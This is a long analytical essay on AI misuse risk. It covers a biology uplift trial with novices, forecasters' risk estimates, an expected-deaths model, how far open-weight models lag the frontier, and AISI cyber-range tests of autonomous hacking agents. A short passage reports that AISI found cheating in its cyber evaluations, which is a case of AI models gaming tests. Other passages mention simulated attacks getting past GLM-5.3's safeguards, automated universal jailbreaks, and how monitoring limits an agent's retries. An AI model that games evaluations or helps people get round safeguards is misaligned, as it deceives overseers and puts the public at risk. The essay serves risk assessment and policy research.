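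Participants with AI did tend to get further before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. That may matter for a real attacker, who could keep working for longer than eight weeks.

The trial tested whether AI helps novices with separate laboratory tasks. It did not cover setting up and equipping a laboratory, buying materials, combining the steps into one project, or planning or carrying out an attack. Completing the tasks therefore did not show that participants could make a dangerous pathogen on their own. However, they could work on the tasks only during their four-hour sessions, a limit that a determined attacker would not have. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or organised groups, who might use the same advice much better.

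The study also cannot show how well safeguards work, because the classifiers were off, but it does give some evidence of how much added risk there is for safeguards to remove.

### Bad advice and unpractised hands

The trial's result could mean that novices lacked practical skill or that the models gave poor advice. The difference matters because developers can improve the advice much faster than people can gain years of experience. At first, a lack of practical skill seemed the more likely explanation. In the DNA task, participants had to choose materials and a method at a computer before doing any laboratory work. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 then completed the task.

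Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks. Many people had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, leaving 29 with a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the laboratory work might therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than the 21 per cent suggested by the first count.

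If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, much of the failure came from work done at a computer, where AI ought to be most useful. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

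Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could show more uplift. This is reasonable, but no completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so nobody has shown that better answers help people finish more laboratory work.

Other researchers doubt that practical skill was ever much of a barrier. This skill is often called tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down or teach. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together routine techniques, which take days or weeks to learn, and the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They think the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the routine skills, and point out that schoolchildren and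 amateurs already learn many of these.

The trial partly supports them. Growing cells takes careful handling that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the novices managed it with only the internet. But few of those novices completed all three core tasks, so learning each technique may be much easier than getting a whole series of them to work.

If Jia and colleagues are right, the danger without AI is higher than many people think. That wouldn't necessarily mean AI adds more risk, because AI provides little uplift for skills that people can easily learn without it. But good AI advice on the remaining problems could matter more. The case for DNA screening would also be stronger, since screening doesn't depend on attackers lacking skill.

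### What forecasters learned from the trial

Parry and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the results before they came out.

| Median forecast of who would complete the core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
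| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the groups expected AI to help, but they overestimated how many novices would succeed without it. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors. Perhaps experts forget how hard a technique is for someone who has never tried it, although 17 people are too few to be sure.

These errors were overestimates of how much AI's answers would help a beginner. Most participants in the 2025 survey made the opposite error, expecting AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on written questions. A forecaster could have made both mistakes by assuming that models' ability to answer hard questions and their usefulness to beginners would rise together.

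Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A revision of this size was sensible because the trial covered only one kind of attacker and a few stages of an attack, using models that their developers would soon replace.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a different result would change their estimates. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7 per cent instead of 0.3. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the estimated risk. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3 per cent.

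It makes sense for the risk to grow more slowly than the uplift, because novices still have to get through every other stage and some of the danger comes from people who are already skilled. The question also counted accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as human-caused, so the risk from misuse could have grown much more than the total. If half of the 0.3 per cent came from accidents that AI left unchanged, the deliberate part would have to grow about 3.7-fold, from 0.15 to 0.55 per cent, for the total to reach 0.7 per cent.

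After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected AI's help to novices to grow only slowly. Their median forecast for an AI group's success rate was 7 per cent in a 2026 trial and 11 per cent in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, so the 2026 forecast may be too low, which a repeat of the trial would test.

### From a test result to expected deaths

Even a trial with a clear result would measure only how many people could do some laboratory work, while a government needs to know how many people might die. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a way to estimate deaths from such results. He considers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with a virus, which leaves out states, larger organisations and agents such as anthrax.

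His calculation multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = people × share able to make a virus × share not caught or stopped × share who try in a year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He does this separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else who might be relevant, then adds up the results. He draws on past cases of bioterrorism for some quantities, but for others he has to rely on expert interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other kinds of event.

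For the middle group, for example, Righetti assumes about 20 million people with science or engineering degrees, of whom 1 per cent, or 200,000, could synthesise a virus in a laboratory. He then supposes that AI raises the share to 11 per cent, or 2.2 million people, and that easier attacks tempt more of those who are capable, so that six in 100 million try each year instead of three. Before allowing for people who are caught or stopped, expected attempts by this group rise from one every 167 years to about one every eight years.

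The total risk rises by less. Biologists with doctorates account for about half of the attempts before AI, and their attempts only double because many of them already have the skills. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates come from a simulation that draws each quantity from a range, so multiplying the central values does not reproduce them exactly.

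Righetti's 90 per cent intervals for the yearly chance are very wide, running from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI help and from 0.15 to 13 per cent with it. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians for the risk with AI, equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths a year. The other surveys show increases of a similar order.

| Estimate | Ability assumed | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it | Increase |
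|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team on the virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Half of non-experts can synthesise influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 times |
| Parry and colleagues | AI raises novices' success from 5% to 25% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 times |
| Righetti | AI coaches people in laboratory work and attack planning | 0.15% | 1.0% | 6.7 times |
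| Righetti's reviewers | The same as Righetti | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 times |

The agreement between the three surveys is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti with his survey, and its staff ran the other two. The estimates also cover different events, since Righetti leaves out accidents and large groups. Still, they suggest that informed people think the chance is small but would rise substantially if AI gave real help.

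Righetti's method is most useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks that hardly any graduate would attempt mass murder can lower the estimate of how many would. Someone who expects AI to help people discover new dangerous viruses can add that possibility, which raises Righetti's estimate to about 50,000 expected deaths a year. The method also shows where safeguards and countermeasures would change the estimate. A filter that withholds laboratory help reduces the number of people able to carry out an attack, and DNA screening increases the share of attackers who are stopped.

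Righetti's estimate applies if AI enables an additional 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps produce satisfactory attack plans. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's 6.6 per cent. The top of the confidence interval was 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17 per cent, which would be a gain of just over ten points. The trial therefore makes a gain of that size from mid-2025 models unlikely but doesn't quite rule it out, and its tasks were easier than making influenza.

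### Acting before the results arrive

Newer models have made the trial out of date as a measure of current capabilities, and it will be hard for any trial to keep up. Righetti, who helped run it, writes in his commentary for METR that setting it up took four people more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, and a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but he thinks the shortage of people able to run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money.

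He proposes running trials about every six months and using quicker tests for models released in between. Researchers should also start designing studies of whether AI helps teams of experts, even though such teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define. Testing only novices could miss the people who would become dangerous first.

The latest developer study, published in November, falls far short of this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection compared help from an early version of its Beam model with help from Kimi K3, and judged the plans by whether they contained 14 elements needed for success. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the company says the results were not statistically significant.

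A comparison with Kimi K3 can't show how much help either model gives compared with the internet, so it would miss the build-up of small increases that Bengio and colleagues warn about. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Those trials could give a firmer answer if they include a group with only the internet.

Because trials take so long to show that safeguards are needed, Righetti wants developers to build them beforehand. Good biological classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using safeguards early also lets a company find out which legitimate scientists its filters block by mistake, and correct the filters before the stakes are high.

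His own estimates show why waiting could be dangerous. If AI crossed his thresholds, it would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose the chance of that happening before the next trial's results were one in ten, and that precautions removed 89 per cent of the added risk, as the experts in the 2025 survey thought. Having the precautions ready would then prevent about 1,070 expected deaths for each year of delay. The one in ten chance is invented, and the other two figures rest on judgement. But even a tenth of that benefit could justify a filter that blocked few legitimate users.

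This reasoning works best for closed models. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the filters the same day. Righetti thinks a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. For an open-weight model, the trial has to come before the release.

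## How much time restricted access buys

Restrictions on access may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. If so, their value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in the meantime.

### The frontier and a fixed level of ability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the case for restricting access. But she doesn't think governments should try to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She expects that policy to fail and to damage freedom.

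Her argument depends on what a policy is meant to restrict. Some policies target the frontier, meaning the best current systems, whatever they can do. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government that wants to follow the frontier only has to watch a few very large companies. Other policies target a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the power grid. The first model to reach that level may be very expensive to train, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly.

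Suppose the cost of reproducing a model falls by 90% every two years, about the rate one company claimed for GPT-3. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million to reproduce after two years and $100,000 after six, which many small businesses could afford.

Preventing terrorism means restricting access to a fixed level of capability, because a terrorist needs a model good enough for the attack, not the best one in the world. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become both more invasive and less effective.

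She thinks a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research organisation's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that the delay is a year or less. The estimate is for running a model, which takes far less computing power than training one, but once someone has published the weights, nobody else has to train the model.

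The distinction also applies to chip controls. Toner thinks export controls could realistically reduce the number of actors able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for compute security therefore looks much more useful for slowing rivals at the frontier than for keeping an existing ability from terrorists.

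### The adaptation buffer

Some supporters of open models conclude from this that governments should leave access alone. Toner replies that leaving it alone does nothing about the danger. She proposes that governments treat the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies rework their security or by stockpiling protective equipment.

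She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability for a limited time, so she favours companies keeping their newest models private for a while. The other is to forecast better, so that defenders can start before the capability exists. She counts companies' uplift trials on biological weapons as this kind of forecasting. In her view, the buffer for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help.

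Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. If several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. Even a single threat could cause huge damage if infrastructure operators proved very hard to reform, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still thinks that using the buffer well is a better goal than clamping down on access.

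### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest score that day on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag rises to six months if a statistical tie is not enough and the open model must have the higher score. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

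*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from February. On the networks it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. It was therefore four to seven months behind, whereas open-weight models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025.

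Other estimates for hacking are similar. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on offensive tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at 6 to 7 months for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's cyber index.

The newest figures for general ability include a much shorter lag between closed and open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

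For planning a defence, the 64-day figure matters more than the 93-day one, because the buffer for an ability ends when an open model first has it. The 64 days apply only to the most advanced things Kimi K3.1 Pro could do. Defenders had longer to prepare for easier abilities, which closed models had gained earlier.

### Scores and dangerous abilities

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models. An unreleased model can lengthen the buffer, but this helps defenders only if the developer warns them about the model or lets them use it.

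A general score can also overstate or understate a model's strength in the one ability that matters. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, by Raschka's measure, but The Decoder reports that the British and American hacking tests put it far behind the leading American models.

The buffer from restricting Mythos Preview lasted about five months before an open model, GLM-5.3, caught up on one dangerous ability. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could build complete, working attacks on software. AISI warned in July that its lag figures could not predict whether open models would repeat that advance, and CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back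 in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

Those results come from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But they fit the other estimates reasonably well, and a difference of six successes in 410 could easily be due to chance.

Attackers may also get more out of a weaker open model than a stronger closed one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple simulated attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

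Extra attempts help when a model fails through bad luck, but not when it can't do one of the steps at all. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of tests by the company Vals, reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of its objectives in simulated break-ins, against 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model achieved 27.

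The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. In AISI's tests, nobody defended the networks and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, so the four to seven months can't be used as an estimate of the delay for biological attacks. An open model could be further behind on virology than on hacking, or hardly behind at all.

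### The unprotected period

A simple formula connects these lags to the time that defences take:

unprotected period = the larger of 0 and D − (W + R)

D is the time needed to build a defence. W is the time between defenders being warned of a capability and the capability reaching the frontier, and R is the further time until it is widely available. Defenders who start as soon as the warning arrives therefore have W + R in total. R is Toner's buffer as Epoch AI and AISI measure it, and W is the extra time she hopes to gain from forecasting.

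With no warning and a lag of four months, a defence that takes three months is ready a month early, so there is no unprotected period. A defence that takes 24 months leaves people unprotected for 20 months, or for eight if there is a year's warning. These values of D are invented, and a later section considers how long real defences take.

| Time to build the defence (D) | No warning, 4-month lag | No warning, 7-month lag | 12 months' warning, 4-month lag |
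|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 24 months | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| 36 months | 32 | 29 | 20 |

The difference between four months and seven, the ends of AISI's range, matters little for a defence that takes two or three years. A month of warning shortens the unprotected period as much as a month of restriction, without depriving anyone of a useful model. But a forecast helps only if people believe it. If a government spends the first six months of a year's warning deciding whether to act, the 24-month defence leaves a gap of 14 months instead of eight.

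The formula assumes that a defence gives no protection until it is finished, although a half-finished patching programme already protects some hospitals. It also counts people as unprotected from the day the capability spreads, although a biological attacker would need months to prepare. Both simplifications overstate the gap. If a model's weights were stolen, the formula would understate it, because R would end for the thieves on the day of the theft.

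### Why the order of decisions matters

A published model is a set of files, and anyone who has downloaded them can copy them and pass them on. As AISI points out, the developer can't improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation. A government can order a website to delete the files, but it can't find every copy on a private machine.

Because a developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, waiting has some value whenever better evidence is on its way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a one in ten chance that its model would enable a disaster costing $1 billion, and that a three-month trial would settle the question. Publishing the weights brings benefits worth $10 million a month. Waiting for the trial gives up $30 million in benefits and avoids an expected loss of $100 million, so the developer should wait. If the chance were one in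 50, the expected loss would be $20 million, and the developer should publish.

A developer has less reason to delay publishing a model if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable one. But the competitor can reason the same way, so each may publish because it expects the other to. Only an agreement or a rule that covers both would make waiting worthwhile for either.

Testers of an open-weight model also have to leave a margin for improvements that users may discover after its release. The Decoder reports that in Lyptus Research's tests, with two million tokens to process (the small pieces of text that models read and write), OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the same model could handle tasks that take a person 10.5 hours.

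Governments, too, can act most usefully before a model's weights are released. The four days between the assessment of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights gave governments time to warn people but very little time to protect them.

### What a few months are worth

Supporters of nonproliferation can accept these measurements and still defend restrictions, because each month of delay before the defence is ready shortens the unprotected period by a month. If AI added 12,000 expected deaths a year, as in Righetti's estimate, a restriction that kept its help from all attackers for four months would prevent about 4,000 of them.

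They can also point to a report by Fasano and colleagues that Anthropic's trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. A study summarised by Mediafax found that 13 large American firms with access to Mythos disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms without it. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the 13 disclosed about 40 per cent more. Anthropic chose the 13, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of firm it picked.

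On this view, defenders only have to stay one generation ahead of attackers, rather than keep any particular ability from them forever. They can use each new model to defend against attackers who have the previous one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. In the formula, it works when D is shorter than R. A browser maker that can find and fix flaws within three months can stay ahead indefinitely if open models are four months behind. With the same lag, a water company that needs 24 months to replace its equipment gets each defence 20 months late, however good the newest model is. A frontier model might design a vaccine against a virus that an older model helped to make, but people would still have to test and manufacture it.

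Even for browsers, publishing a fix can help attackers until users receive it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The events after GLM-5.3's release don't settle how much the head start helped. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing, more than a month after the weights came out, that little had changed and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had been open in April. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view that open models speed up an existing problem rather than create a new kind of disaster, but he says he is nervous about it. The five months may have been unnecessary, or the damage may have stayed limited because defenders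 had used that time to fix the worst flaws.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They object to making it the main defence, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could end the restriction suddenly. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to prepare, and a government counts on 12 months' warning followed by 12 months of restricted access. The defence would then be ready just as the restriction ended. But if somebody learns to train an equally capable model cheaply two months after the ability reaches the frontier, the period of restricted access, R, falls from 12 months to 2, and people are unprotected for 10 months. If the government had trusted the restriction, ignored the warning and started work only when the ability reached the frontier, they would be unprotected for 22 months.

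The two camps may be closer than this suggests. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare, and she supports that too. Even that delay would be several times longer than the current lag, so defenders should not rely on it until someone has shown how to enforce it. A water company that needs two years to prepare should start now and plan for a lag of months.

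## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly

How much warning a water company gets of dangerous AI abilities depends partly on how suddenly they arrive. Forecasters can follow a gradual trend and tell the company roughly when to expect an ability, but if one arrives suddenly, the company may first hear of it when a frontier model already has it, and then have only a few months before open models catch up.

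### Four events that people call a jump

A capability jump is a rise in usable dangerous ability that is faster than institutions expected or can adjust to. People use the term for at least four kinds of event, some of which are much easier for an outside observer to foresee than others.

In a trend break, the rate of progress itself changes, and a new model performs much better than the earlier trend suggested. Nobody can foresee this by extrapolating the trend. Even afterwards, observers need to see several more models to tell whether the jump was a single leap or the start of a faster trend. The developer learns of the jump earlier, while it is still training the model, so outsiders mostly depend on the developer to tell them.

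AI capabilities can cross a dangerous threshold even if they keep improving at the same pace. A ladder that gets a foot longer every year can't reach a 20-foot window until the year it is 20 feet long. An outsider can foresee that year by measuring the ladder, if they also know the window's height. With AI, it is often harder to know what level of capability would be dangerous than to measure the current level.

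Unlocking happens when somebody gets more out of an existing model through better tools, a larger budget or further training. In the Lyptus Research tests, five times as many tokens let the same model handle hacking tasks that were more than three times as long. Further training might also restore an ability that a developer removed. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not last if someone trained the models further. Outsiders can estimate part of this hidden ability by testing with larger budgets, but they can't foresee methods that nobody has thought of.

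Finally, access can widen suddenly even if the best model stays the same, because a developer releases a model, a thief steals its weights, or a safeguard fails. Planned releases are the easiest to foresee, since companies announce them and the usual lag of open models behind the best ones suggests roughly when they will come. Thefts and jailbreaks follow no schedule, although outsiders can expect some of them. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

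The difference matters when a government chooses its precautions, because a test before release can detect a threshold crossing but not an unlocking that happens a year later, when the weights may already be public.

### How steady progress gives a sudden result

Threshold crossings are common in tasks with many steps. Suppose an attack needs 32 independent steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and one failure ends the attack. The whole attack then succeeds with probability p³².

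| Chance of success at each step (p) | Chance that all 32 steps succeed | Average steps completed before a failure or the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising p, the chance of success at each step, from 0.80 to 0.90 makes almost no difference that a victim would notice. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.98, a smaller improvement, lifts the attack's chance of success from about 3 per cent to about 52 per cent. Someone who counted only completed attacks would therefore see nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise, even if the number of steps completed had grown steadily. Defenders can benefit from the same effect, since security measures that lowered p from 0.98 to 0.95 at every step would cut the chance of a successful attack from about 52 per cent to 19 per cent.

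The steps in a real attack are neither independent nor equally hard. Suppose a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each of 31 steps and 2 per cent of the time at the remaining one. It completes the attack 1.5 per cent of the time. If a new version succeeds at the hard step 90 per cent of the time, it completes the attack 66 per cent of the time, although the average success rate across the 32 steps has only risen from 96 to 99 per cent. Counting the steps a model can complete gives much less warning in this case, because each new model gets stuck at the same step until one can do it reliably.

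Agents can also try again, which helps only if they have every skill the attack requires. With p at 0.90, an agent that gets two independent tries at each step passes each step 99 per cent of the time and completes the whole attack 72 per cent of the time. With three tries, it completes the attack 97 per cent of the time. A larger budget can therefore take the same model from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. An attacker could instead repeat the whole attack. If each attempt has a 3.4 per cent chance of success, 70 independent attempts have a 91 per cent chance of at least one success.

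Failed attempts can set off alarms. Suppose the agent can retry without limit, but each failure has a one in five chance of alerting a security team, which then ends the attack. With p still at 0.90, the chance of success is 49 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if half of all failures raise the alarm, and back to 3.4 per cent if all of them do. Good monitoring therefore removes much of the benefit of retrying, and tests without monitoring don't measure this effect.

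A failed step in a biology laboratory can waste days and materials, and a novice may not know which step went wrong, so nobody can make seventy attempts overnight.

### What the British cyber ranges found

AISI has measured attacks of this kind on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising break-ins. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts without login details and has to complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours.

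AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first full completion of the range, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished.

These averages fit the simple formula fairly well. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a p of about 0.953, and 22 steps to about 0.976. With those values, the formula predicts about two complete successes in ten for Opus and between four and five for Mythos. AISI saw none for Opus and three for Mythos. With so few attempts, chance could explain why the results fell below the predictions, but so could a few unusually hard steps. Either way, making each step a little over two percentage points more reliable could account for much of the change from no successes to three in ten.

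AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model, tested soon afterwards, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range based on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the part of the network that resembled an ordinary office. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the stronger version was the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. Anyone who relied on AISI's first results was therefore judging a weaker model than the one already in use.

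Neither range had anyone defending it. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, "Zero Energy", with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The corporate, management and research networks each have their own system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for attacks.

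Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal. AISI told the agent to recover the hash (a scrambled but reusable form) of the password for the research network's main administrator account, and gave it no hints.

| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
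| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

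Sol was already good at hacking. In July it had the best result on The Last Ones of the models in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, ahead of Mythos 5. Yet Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. Luck is unlikely to explain Astra's result, because a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty.

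### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure the underlying models' capabilities rather than what a customer can do with them. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version and the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help.

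The network was also easier to attack than AISI had intended, because a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting inside. The comparison with Sol should still hold if Sol had the same advantage. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

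The defence had other gaps. No people or AI systems responded to alarms. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest patches. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. In July AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached a goal as well as whether it did.

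Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that they provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". The earlier calculation about alarms shows how much evasion could matter. A British government article, *When AI leaves the lab*, also warns that tests in artificial settings give a limited picture of real use.

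Some of the limitations could instead make the test understate the danger. AISI thinks the models could do better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering them, and it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, because many are less secure than the simulated one. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about the best-defended banks but somewhat stronger evidence about ordinary companies with nobody watching their networks at night.

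### Whether the jump is in the model or the measure

Researchers argued about sudden abilities long before these tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It collects tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size and then did far better. It concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

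Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If only exact answers get credit, a sum with one wrong digit scores zero. A model can therefore get steadily better at each digit and still score almost nothing until it gets nearly all of them right. Small chances of error add up in the same way in the 32-step calculation, which has more steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for the same answers, much of the suddenness disappeared.

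The Last Ones supports them up to a point. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps to Opus 4.6's 16, a large but not startling improvement, but it finished three in ten attacks, whereas Opus 4.6 finished none.

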